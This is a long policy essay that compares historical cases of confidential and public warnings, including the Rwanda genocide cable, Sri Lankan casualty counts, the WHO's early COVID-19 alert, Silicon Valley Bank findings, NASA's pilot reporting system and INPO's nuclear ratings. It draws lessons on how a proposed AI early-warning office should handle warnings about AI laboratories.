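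The informant said he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He claimed his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops, and he offered to reveal a store of at least 135 weapons if the UN protected his family. Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours, though he admitted it might be a trap.

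Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, led the independent inquiry that the United Nations (1999) later commissioned. His team had unrestricted access to UN documents and found that Dallaire had sent the cable to the Secretary-General's military adviser, who shared it with the heads of the peacekeeping department, including Kofi Annan. The department heads told the mission to do nothing until it received guidance. The next day they refused to allow a raid on the weapons because they believed the Security Council had not given the mission that power.

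Instead, they told Dallaire and the UN's envoy, Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and to assume that he knew nothing about it. This was strange, because Dallaire had complained to the president only a week earlier about weapons reaching his supporters. The two men also briefed the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States.

The private warning therefore went to a president whose own party's militia was preparing the killings. Habyarimana denied any knowledge and promised to investigate. UN headquarters wanted an answer within 48 hours, but three weeks later he still had not given one. Booh Booh and Dallaire also confronted the head of the party, who denied that its militia was involved. According to Booh Booh, the party head seemed unnerved and had reportedly ordered his people to hand out weapons faster. Booh Booh still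 thought confronting the president and the party head had been a good idea.

An AI office could make the same mistake by taking its evidence to an executive responsible for the danger, so it should secure copies first.

The Security Council did not see the cable. In *Tracing the Rwanda ‘Genocide Fax’*, Kovanda (2014) recalled that he was the Council's president when it arrived and that nobody ever shared it with the Council, although the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, later asserted that somebody had. Boutros-Ghali told Carlsson's team that he did not see the cable himself until later, even though his office had a copy.

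Officials told the inquiry that they felt unable to tell the Council more, partly because Rwanda's government had just taken a seat on it. But Rwanda's president already knew the main points, because the UN had told him. Keeping them from the Council hid them only from governments that might have strengthened the mission. The informant's safety justified withholding his identity, but not the existence of a plan to kill thousands of people.

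The United Nations inquiry found it "incomprehensible" that officials had not followed up the informant's information more forcefully, though it did not criticise headquarters for refusing the raid, since the limits of the mission's mandate were unclear. It said officials should have kept pressing the president, and told the Council by early February at the latest, when it was clear that he had done nothing. The inquiry attributed the UN's failure mainly to a lack of resources and will. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the United States and other permanent members were also pressing the peacekeeping department daily to avoid another disaster like the one in Somalia, where peacekeepers had died in 1993.

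There is good evidence that publication alone would not have produced that will. In August 1993 the UN published a report by its own investigator of unlawful executions, Waly Bacre Ndiaye, who described massacres of Tutsi and discussed whether to call them genocide. The UN's key decision-makers largely ignored it. Dallaire had not heard of it when he led the team that planned the mission, and later said that reading it would have made him reconsider how many troops to request.

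The killing began in April 1994, and television soon showed bodies floating down a river from Rwanda. On 7 April Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its troops, which the informant had said was the extremists' aim. On 21 April the Council cut the UN force to a minimum, although the massacres were public knowledge by then. About 800,000 people died in roughly 100 days.

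Publishing the cable in January might have achieved more, because prevention would have taken less effort then. Carlsson's team thought that a force of 2,500, the size of the one in Rwanda, should have been able to stop or at least limit the first massacres if properly equipped and led. But the governments that knew most about the threat, including France and the United States, had wanted a smaller mission. Publication could have embarrassed them, and it would have informed the Council members who later pushed for stronger action. Telling the whole Council in confidence would also have informed those members, without the risk to the informant.

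### The casualty figures from Sri Lanka

By early 2009, Sri Lanka's army had trapped the Tamil Tigers, a separatist armed group, in a shrinking area of the north called the Wanni, along with hundreds of thousands of civilians. The UN had withdrawn its international staff in September 2008, after the government said it could no longer guarantee their safety, but the Red Cross had stayed. A review panel led by Charles Petrie examined about 7,000 documents and reported to the United Nations (2012). It noted that nobody seemed to have questioned the logic of withdrawing in response to a safety warning from the government whose forces were the main threat.

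At the end of January two UN employees returned to Colombo, the capital, from a food convoy that shelling had trapped for two weeks. They had documented the killing of civilians, but the UN had no procedure for using their evidence. A few colleagues formed a group to count casualties. They required three independent sources for each death or injury, so their totals were deliberately low.

On 7 February the resident coordinator, the UN's most senior official in the country, sent the government some of the results in a letter. He wrote that at least 3,700 civilians had been killed or injured in just over two weeks, with more than 1,000 of them killed. The UN had attributed most of the casualties to government fire, but he left that out and stressed the Tigers' "grave responsibility". He also told the government that the UN would not mention the specifics publicly. Within hours the foreign minister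 called him to a tense meeting, where the government denied the casualties and told the UN to re-examine its methods.

A month later he and some colleagues told foreign diplomats that at least 2,683 people had been killed and 7,241 injured up to 2 March, two-thirds of them inside the latest zone where the government had told civilians to shelter. They did not present a sheet, prepared by the counting group, showing that government fire had reportedly caused a large majority of the casualties.

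The UN's human rights office then decided to publish the figures. According to TamilNet's *Blacked-out Portions of Charles Petrie's Report* (2015), which reproduces passages the UN removed from Petrie's report, several senior officials at a meeting on 12 March did not stand by the numbers and called them "not verified". The next day, the Secretary-General's chief of staff, the UN's humanitarian chief and the resident coordinator all asked the human rights office to remove the figures and the references to possible crimes. The office published them anyway on 14 March.

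This was the closest thing to a test of publication during the war. The shelling continued, but it was a poor test because the UN undermined its own statement. The government quoted the UN officials who doubted the numbers, and the UN's Sri Lanka website said the numbers could not be "fully, reliably, and independently assessed". An AI office whose staff disagree about a test result should resolve the disagreement before publishing a warning, or describe it in the warning, so that a laboratory cannot reveal it later.

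The officials' doubts about verification are hard to take at face value, because the United Nations panel found that the UN had condemned the Tigers using information it had verified in the same way. Officials also explained that they softened their warnings because criticising the government would endanger humanitarian access, but the government was already allowing almost none. UN food deliveries fell from about 20% of what people needed in September to almost nothing by May.

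Petrie's panel blamed the whole system more than any individual. Nobody at headquarters was clearly responsible for responding to the killings, and the UN's most senior committee discussed Sri Lanka only once in the last nine months of the war. The resident coordinator lacked experience of armed conflict. He also ran the humanitarian operation and the UN's development office and was responsible for staff safety, so he had several reasons not to anger the government. A leaked summary of the review, published by Inner City Press, describes a "culture of trade-offs" that dominated decisions in the field and at headquarters.

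The leaked summary records disagreement over whether publishing the numbers early would have saved lives. Some people thought it could have averted many deaths, while others doubted that this was the right question. A separate UN panel later found credible estimates of up to 40,000 civilian deaths. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier count, which was a minimum, but a large share of the deaths probably came after the February letter, so a warning at that point could still have made a difference.

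By early February, several non-permanent members of the Security Council wanted a formal discussion of Sri Lanka but could not persuade enough of the others, partly because UN officials had told them so little. In a briefing on 27 February, the humanitarian chief spoke of dozens of deaths a day but did not give the casualty totals or say who was mostly responsible. Some members came to rely on reports from campaign groups. The casualty totals would have helped the governments that wanted a discussion make their case, though other members might still have refused to act.

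Publicity helped change governments' positions after the war. In May 2009 the UN's Human Rights Council adopted a resolution based on Sri Lanka's own draft, but in 2012 it passed one that pressed the country on accountability. Petrie's panel credits the shift partly to published reports, and describes a 2011 British television documentary as reportedly very powerful. The UN had already had access to much of the film's information for some time.

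One private approach that came with a threat did seem to work. After the war the army held about 280,000 people in closed camps that the UN helped to run. In September 2009 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, wrote to Sri Lanka's president that the UN could not support closed camps for much longer. The panel thought that this and other high-level interventions, possibly helped by an approaching election, persuaded the government to let people leave earlier than it had planned. The government risked losing UN support if it refused, much as governments in Kelley's study risked losing the chance to join the EU.

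The UN withheld part of its review of this secrecy. It blacked out the account of the 12 March meeting, and The Christian Science Monitor's *UN slams its own response to Sri Lanka's civil war* reported that the official version appeared without its executive summary. An AI office that wants outsiders to review its conduct should let them publish without asking permission, except for details that would identify sources or help attackers.

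### Quiet diplomacy and open criticism in Myanmar

After Petrie's report, the UN promised to put human rights first in a crisis. It faced a similar choice in Myanmar, where the army had long persecuted the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, the army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh.

The *Guardian* reported in October 2017 that a consultant, Richard Horsey, had sent the UN's office in Myanmar a warning that spring, predicting a serious deterioration within months and saying that the UN was not prepared. Unnamed UN sources told the newspaper that the office had suppressed his review because its head disliked the analysis. The office rejected broader accusations that she had stifled internal debate, and outsiders cannot settle the matter from anonymous accounts.

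Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, reviewed how the UN acted in Myanmar from 2010 to 2018. He found a deep split between officials who favoured quiet diplomacy and those who wanted open criticism. The first group hoped to support the country's transition from military rule, keep development projects running and retain access to the Rohingya. The second group thought that silence encouraged the army. The UN's leaders never settled the disagreement. According to UN News (2019), Rosenthal concluded that "systemic and structural failures" had prevented the UN from carrying out a unified strategy, and that it had been "relatively impotent" in working with the authorities to reverse the decline in human rights.

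In a joint letter published by Human Rights Watch (2019), 16 organisations described a UN failure to stop the violence "or even draw attention to" it. This fairly describes the Myanmar office, but other parts of the UN were outspoken. In September 2017 the UN's human rights chief, Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, publicly called the campaign a "textbook example of ethnic cleansing". Hundreds of thousands more Rohingya fled afterwards. His criticism may have come too late, because the army had already started. China could also protect Myanmar in the Security Council.

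The split between quiet diplomats and public critics within the UN probably weakened both methods. Myanmar's government could wait out the diplomats because nobody had agreed when they would go public, and it could dismiss the critics because other UN officials were still friendly. In an AI office, agreeing in advance on what would trigger publication would settle this argument and give impatient staff less reason to leak.

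### Why the WHO had to ask China first

The International Health Regulations are the treaty rules on reporting outbreaks. They let the World Health Organization (WHO) use unofficial information, such as news reports, but it must first consult the state where the outbreak is reportedly happening and try to verify the information. The state has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If it refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other governments. The regulations also limit when the WHO can pass on information that a state has reported about itself.

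On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia. The notices leaked online, and WHO staff saw the reports the next day. On 1 January the WHO asked China for verification. China replied on 3 January that it had 44 cases, and the WHO alerted all member states on 5 January and published a notice. Asking China privately first therefore delayed the alert by only a few days, even though China missed the 24-hour deadline for replying.

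More serious delays followed. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that three Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before a team of scientists published it on 11 January. In recordings the agency obtained, WHO officials complained privately that China was giving them too little data. In public, the WHO praised China's openness, hoping this would bring more information. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree, so the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 30 January.

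The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf led at the request of the WHO's members, published its main report in May 2021. The panel thought the COVID-19 outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. It blamed rules that kept the WHO from acting on early evidence as a precaution. In an earlier report, the panel had found that Chinese authorities could have applied stronger health measures that January.

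Faster publication would have given governments more time, but the panel was just as critical of what they did after the public alarm. Most of them waited to see what would happen, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month, because the WHO had already published the most serious warning it could issue. Many ministers did not believe that the virus would reach them in force, or did not want to pay for precautions before it had.

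The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval, and to send investigators anywhere at short notice. It also proposed limiting the WHO's director-general to a single seven-year term, so that they would not need governments' votes for re-election. Member states agreed to amend the regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The amendments created a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". They still required the WHO to consult the affected state first, and did not give it the general power to publish immediately that the panel had requested.

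This is a discouraging precedent for an AI office. Even after a pandemic killed millions, governments would not give an international body that much freedom to embarrass them. An office is more likely to get the power to publish if its founding law includes it, before laboratories and their governments have a scandal to hide.

The WHO had to learn of the outbreak before it could publish anything, and it learned because somebody leaked the notices. An early warning office would also depend on people close to the danger, and would need to hear from them before the AI laboratory gave its official account.

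### Thirty-one findings at Silicon Valley Bank

A bank supervisor has much more power than the UN or the WHO. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can demand almost any document, and they send a bank findings that its managers must address. Some findings require immediate attention. The bank is not allowed to publish any of the findings, and the examiners don't publish them either.

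Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, published a review in which he reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The review is unusual because it compares the warnings at the failed bank with those at similar banks, while most inquiries describe only the disaster.

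The examiners had identified several of the right problems. In November 2021 they issued six findings about the bank's ability to find cash in an emergency, and in May 2022 they issued three about weak oversight by its board and managers. That summer they lowered its management rating and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing problems. They also planned to lower its rating for the risk from rising interest rates. The bank failed before they finished either the memorandum or the second downgrade.

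Barr gave several reasons for the slow escalation. The bank had tripled in size in two years and moved to a different supervisory team with stricter standards, so the examiners gave it time to adjust. They did not fully understand how vulnerable it was, and they worked by consensus and kept collecting evidence when they should have acted. Staff told the reviewers that a policy change had put them under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Barr took office in July 2022 and had an obvious interest in blaming earlier policies, but the 31 findings do not depend on his opinion.

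This is the clearest case of people believing a private warning without acting on it. The examiners wrote the findings themselves and had the legal power to do more. An AI office with excellent access and strong powers could fail in the same way, because each delay would seem reasonable. Setting limits in advance on the number and age of unresolved warnings would help. When a laboratory passed either limit, the office would have to refer the matter to a regulator or explain in writing to its auditor why it had not.

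Publishing the findings might have scared the managers into fixing the problems, but it might also have destroyed the bank. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day. American regulators publish formal enforcement orders against banks, but the planned memorandum was informal and would have stayed confidential.

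The bank's public accounts had also shown much earlier that its bonds had lost a great deal of value as interest rates rose, but few depositors reacted until the March announcement. People can therefore ignore published information for months and then panic in a day. This is a strong reason for secrecy in banking but a weaker one in AI, because a laboratory does not collapse overnight when customers stop using its model, and a fall in its share price does not make a dangerous model more dangerous.

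### Which failures publication could have cured

Most of the cases involved more than one kind of failure.

| Case | Never arrived | Not believed | Not acted on | Softened to preserve access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | The Security Council did not receive the cable | Headquarters had doubts about the informant | The president ignored the deadline, and officials did not press him | Not a main finding |
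| Sri Lanka, 2009 | Council members did not receive the full casualty data | Senior officials called the figures unverified | The government kept shelling | Officials left out who was causing most of the deaths |
| Myanmar, 2017 | The local office reportedly held back a critical review | Unclear | Headquarters did not settle on a strategy | Some officials avoided public criticism |
| COVID-19, 2020 | China was slow to share important data | Many governments doubted that they were in danger | Most governments waited through February | The WHO praised China while its officials complained in private |
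| Silicon Valley Bank, 2021–23 | Not the problem | Examiners underestimated the danger | The bank and its examiners moved too slowly | Not a main finding |

Publishing a warning ensures that nobody can keep it from a particular reader, but sending it privately to a second recipient is often enough. If UN officials had been obliged to send the cable to every member of the Security Council, one department could not have decided who saw it. An AI office could send each serious warning to two bodies that do not answer to each other, such as a laboratory's board and a government agency. Publication becomes necessary when all the possible recipients have a reason to suppress the warning.

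Publicity is less reliable when people do not believe the warning. Publishing the evidence lets other experts check it, as happened in April 2009 when satellite photographs of the Wanni, in Sri Lanka, became public and confirmed that heavy shelling had continued. The resident coordinator then played down the analysis in a letter to the government, which published the letter. In Rwanda the evidence came mainly from one man who might have been lying. Publishing his claims would have endangered him without making them easier to verify, so investigators would have helped headquarters more than publicity would.

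Publishing a warning has the least effect when people already believe it and have decided not to act on it, which fits Kelley's results on public criticism without penalties. The Security Council reduced its force in Rwanda while the world's press was watching. Depositors could penalize the bank heavily, but only by starting a run.

The strongest argument for publication is that it discourages officials from softening warnings. The resident coordinator could leave the source of the shelling out of his letter and briefing because few people outside the UN could compare them with the data. If he had known that the counting group would publish its casualty sheet after 30 days, he would have had little reason to omit the source, because the diplomats would soon have noticed the omission.

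However, a rule that every warning must eventually become public could lead staff to soften warnings earlier, when they decide what to write down. The best protection is for one team in an AI office to test the model and write the assessment, while a separate team negotiates with the laboratory over access and repairs and has no right to edit the assessment.

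## Operating records of ombudsmen and confidential reporting systems

Ombudsmen and permanent reporting systems keep records of the years without disasters, which disaster inquiries miss. They write most of these records themselves, and they can count reports much more easily than they can show that they improve safety. But outside reviewers have examined several of these bodies, and accidents have tested others.

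### How pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

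The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, announced a confidential reporting programme in May 1975. The NASA paper *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* explains that the FAA quickly recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which does research and enforces no aviation rules. Under their agreement, the FAA provides the money and the immunity, while NASA sets policy and handles the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

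NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen it within five working days. They group it with other reports of the same event and decide whether it needs full analysis. An analyst may phone the sender to clear up a detail. Staff then remove everything that could identify the sender, return the name strip from the form to the sender as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. If the report was fully analysed, they add the edited version to a public database.

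ASRS therefore publishes the dangers reported to it without revealing who reported them. Its record is good evidence that people will report when a trusted body conceals their identity, but it does not support keeping the dangers secret. It is also much easier to conceal the identity of a pilot among thousands of similar flights than that of a member of a small AI testing team.

Destroying the original reports protects pilots from subpoenas and leaks, but it also prevents auditors from checking what the analysts left out. An early warning office would need to keep its evidence longer, because a laboratory might dispute a finding months later. It could store the source's name separately from the evidence and destroy only the name.

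The FAA's immunity is narrower than its reputation. The agency can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

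This gives pilots a selfish reason to report promptly. AI engineers would need a different incentive, because they mostly fear their employer. A regulator's promise not to fine them would be worth little if the laboratory could still dismiss them.

### What the reports lead to

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million. When a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, the staff send an anonymised alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it. They have issued more than 8,150 alerts in 50 years, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 they issued 36, of which 13 concerned airport facilities or procedures.

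NASA's examples of successful alerts are modest. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. After another alert, an FAA office found that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and arranged a correction. Both fixes were cheap, and the recipients had little reason to resist them.

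The reports have also contributed to larger changes, including a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation and tasks in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But ASRS cannot order anyone to correct a hazard, and nobody who receives an alert has to act on it. NASA acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

Funding limits what the staff can do with so many reports. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, said its funding had been flat since 1997. About 10 part-time experts reviewed every report, but they fully processed only 20%. The FAA funds ASRS and also receives many of its warnings, so it can limit what ASRS finds through the budget, without interfering with any report. An AI office would face a similar risk if its budget came from an agency it might have to criticise.

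### Reports filed before two accidents

Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes, an automated system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two days after the second crash, Fortune (2019) reported that two American pilots had told the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 2018 about MAX aircraft that suddenly tilted down after they turned on the autopilot. A Dallas Morning News investigation, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), found at least five complaints about the model in the database.

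The two pilots' reports probably describe a problem other than MCAS, which works only when the autopilot is off, as an American Airlines pilot pointed out in Talking Points Memo's *Pilots Have Reported Issues In US With New Boeing Jet*. Another captain came closer to identifying the problem months before the second crash, calling the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual.

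The FAA already knew about MCAS from the Indonesian crash, so it did not need ASRS reports to learn of it. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the public learned of the estimate only a year later. Publishing it at once would have given airlines and passengers a strong reason to avoid the aircraft.

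The collision near Washington's Reagan airport on 29 January 2025 is a clearer case of ignored reports. An Army helicopter hit a regional jet that was about to land, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), she told Congress that ASRS and several other systems had for years contained reports of close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport.

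After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport suggested moving or removing the helicopter route, and later repeated the suggestion. FAA managers did neither, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark dangerous "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used that word only for hazards on the ground.

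FAA staff usually reviewed incidents one at a time and focused on whether someone had broken a rule. One automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. Each decision may have been defensible on its own, but nobody was responsible for considering them together. According to the NTSB, the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations was part of the probable cause.

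The people who could have changed their behaviour often did not know they had been involved in a near miss. A collision warning in an airliner's cockpit does not alert the crew of a helicopter that lacks the same equipment. When investigators told one helicopter operator about its part in near misses, it changed its procedures. An AI office could get similar results cheaply by telling every laboratory that uses a particular monitoring method when the method fails at one of them.

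The NTSB recommended that the FAA define what counts as a dangerously close encounter and publish a database of such encounters. This would let people outside the FAA see patterns without learning which pilot or controller reported each encounter. FlightGlobal quoted Homendy as saying that the FAA itself could have used the voluntary reports "any time".

### Nuclear power's private ratings

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its teams spend about two weeks at each plant, roughly every two years, and include experts on loan from other utilities. If they find large enough gaps, they write an "area for improvement" for the plant to address, as INPO executive Jeff Place explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also rates each plant,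 but it keeps the ratings and plant reports from the public.

Political scientist Joseph Rees studied how this works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that one bad accident could shut down the whole industry, which gave each a stake in how well the others ran their plants. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives every utility's latest rating, by name. Executives with poor ratings had to sit among colleagues who knew that their own companies might suffer if those utilities ran their plants badly.

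This works like public naming, but the warning goes only to a small group of people who understand it and can make life unpleasant for whoever ignores it. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, describes the arrangement as unusual because the utilities oversee INPO but have also given it the authority to press them to change.

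A poor INPO evaluation can raise a utility's insurance costs as well as embarrass it, because INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer sponsored by the utilities. The NRC poses a stronger threat because it can shut a plant. Rees thought INPO's influence depended partly on the existence of such a regulator, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's friendly inspectors depend on the threat of tougher sanctions.

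The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how long the private stage can last. In December 1985 an INPO study found that the plant's performance was still declining, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote to the chairman of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that standards were "unacceptably low". In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

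INPO was harsher in its next assessment. It called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and the company's president resigned in February 1988 after the assessment became public, according to Three Mile Island Alert. By then the shutdown had also cost the company a reported $58 million, so publicity was only one of the pressures on him. Pate's private letter was accurate and went to the right person, but the reactors stopped only when a regulator ordered it.

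AI laboratory chief executives might respond to a closed meeting like INPO's, but they have more to gain from a rival's trouble than nuclear utility executives did. In the 1980s nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers. A laboratory could use a competitor's bad rating to win contracts or recruit the competitor's engineers. Closed meetings would work best if executives believed that one serious accident would bring severe restrictions on all of them.

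### What INPO's secrecy cost, and what it missed

In interviews for *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, that publishing plant reports would make staff less candid and companies more defensive. They also feared that utilities would aim to meet the legal minimum rather than exceed it. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep INPO's documents secret, partly to protect the flow of voluntary information.

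The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found a sensible way to use plant evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) without publishing them. NRC inspectors had to read all INPO evaluations of their plant, but could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. They also had to check that the utility had separately reported any serious problem to the NRC, so telling INPO about a problem did not excuse a utility from telling the regulator. An AI law could similarly let a laboratory speak freely to an early warning office while still requiring it to report serious incidents.

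However, the auditors found that private warnings sometimes left the public uninformed. The NRC issued about 90 public notices about safety problems each year. In about 12 cases over two years, it dropped a planned notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. Plant operators still got the warning, but the public never learned that the NRC considered the problem important. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

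Private oversight also displaced some of the regulator's own work. The NRC did 10 special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing something similar. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, was again planning fewer inspections and citing the industry's strong safety culture. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes him calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A government short of AI experts would be similarly tempted to let a confidential office replace its own inspectors.

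Events at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio exposed the weaknesses of both bodies. NRC inspectors reviewed the plant's management in the summer of 1984. The following June, equipment failures and operators' mistakes disabled the system that supplied water to its steam generators. The NRC concluded that studying management was not enough, and began inspecting individual safety systems in depth, from design to testing. An AI office that only read a laboratory's safety policies could likewise miss a dangerous model.

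In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking coolant had corroded a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressure. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had suspected cracks in tubes like the ones that leaked and wanted plants to inspect them, but it had let Davis-Besse delay its shutdown.

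The NRC (2004) wrote in a letter to GAO that a task force had concluded that the regulator, the owner and the industry all failed to follow up on relevant experience from other plants. The finding was awkward for INPO, because spreading such experience is one of its main jobs. The owner, FirstEnergy, had also given the NRC information that did not match what the task force found. With accurate answers, the NRC might have found the damage a few months sooner. In 2006 the company admitted that it had misled the regulator and agreed to pay $28 million.

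Supporters of INPO can cite a long period without another meltdown. Camacho also cites 1998 research at MIT that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But every American nuclear utility joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same years. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

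INPO's biggest current problem is voluntary membership. In April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, a start-up, said it was too early to commit fully. Many of these companies have never built a reactor and have not seen the benefits that persuaded the older utilities to join. A voluntary AI office could likewise sign up the established laboratories but have no access to a reckless newcomer, unless insurers or governments made membership a condition of doing business.

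### Ombudsmen and the limits of persuasion

INPO can rely on insurers and a regulator, but most ombudsmen can rely on little more than their reputation. *A Reappraisal*, a 2016 study by Carole Houk and colleagues for the Administrative Conference of the United States, examined ombudsmen in US federal agencies, where they are usually called "ombuds". The Conference advises agencies on how to run themselves. The study concluded that ombuds could identify systemic problems and help agencies deal with them before they grew. Much of the evidence came from ombuds and the officials who worked with them, so it is better evidence of how the offices operate than of how much harm they prevent.

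The agency that an ombuds may have to criticise normally pays for the office and chooses its head, and it rarely has to follow the office's advice. The Conference responded to the study by recommending standards of independence, impartiality and confidentiality, and periodic reviews by outside evaluators who understand the work. Many offices publish anonymised figures and general trends, but practice varies.

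Confidentiality can also give an agency an excuse, because telling an ombuds about a problem generally does not count in law as telling the agency. Its leaders can truthfully say later that nobody notified them. This rule suits an employee who wants advice before deciding what to do, but it would be a serious flaw in an early warning office, which should keep dated proof that it warned a named person at the laboratory.

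Many ombuds rely on a federal law on settling disputes to keep conversations secret, but that law lets a court order disclosure to prevent harm to public health or safety if the harm is serious enough to outweigh the damage to people's trust in the process. The ombuds therefore does not have to decide alone whether a secret has become too dangerous to keep. A judge with security clearance could make the same decision for an AI office, though someone would have to know enough to bring the case.

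The best-known evidence for persuasion comes from the Netherlands. In *Coercion, Cooperation, and Control* (2001), the legal scholar Marc Hertogh compared how administrative courts and the National Ombudsman influenced government policy. Only the courts can issue binding decisions, but he found the ombudsman had more influence. He attributed this to the ombudsman's cooperative style, since officials were more willing to learn from a discussion than from an imposed judgment.

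Hertogh compared persuasion with compulsion, and publicity was available to both, so his result does not show that secrecy works. The state-funded Dutch ombudsman is chosen by parliament, reports to it every year and publishes investigation reports. A public body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why. Courts and ombudsmen also hear different complaints, and an agency may find it easier to answer letters faster than to change a policy that a judge has found unlawful.

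In a later Dutch case, persuasion failed even with publicity. In August 2017 the ombudsman published a report on 232 families whose childcare benefits the tax authority had stopped while it looked for fraud. He criticised the authority's harsh treatment of the parents and recommended compensation, but the families waited years for proper payment. Members of parliament and journalists kept investigating, the scandal turned out to involve thousands of families, and the government resigned in January 2021. The ombudsman's public criticism was right, but he needed other people to keep up the pressure.

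### A route to Congress with a deadline

Employees of US intelligence agencies risk prosecution if they take secrets to a newspaper. A 1998 law lets them report an "urgent concern" to Congress privately. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not a disagreement about policy. The employee first goes to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

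In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, judged the complaint credible and urgent, and on 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern because it was about the president's conduct and not an intelligence activity. Maguire did not forward it to Congress within seven days, the legal deadline for urgent concerns.

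Atkinson then told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. This prompted the chair of the House committee to issue a subpoena and tell the press about the dispute, and newspapers soon reported the subject of the complaint. Congress received the complaint in late September, just over three weeks after the deadline. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him.

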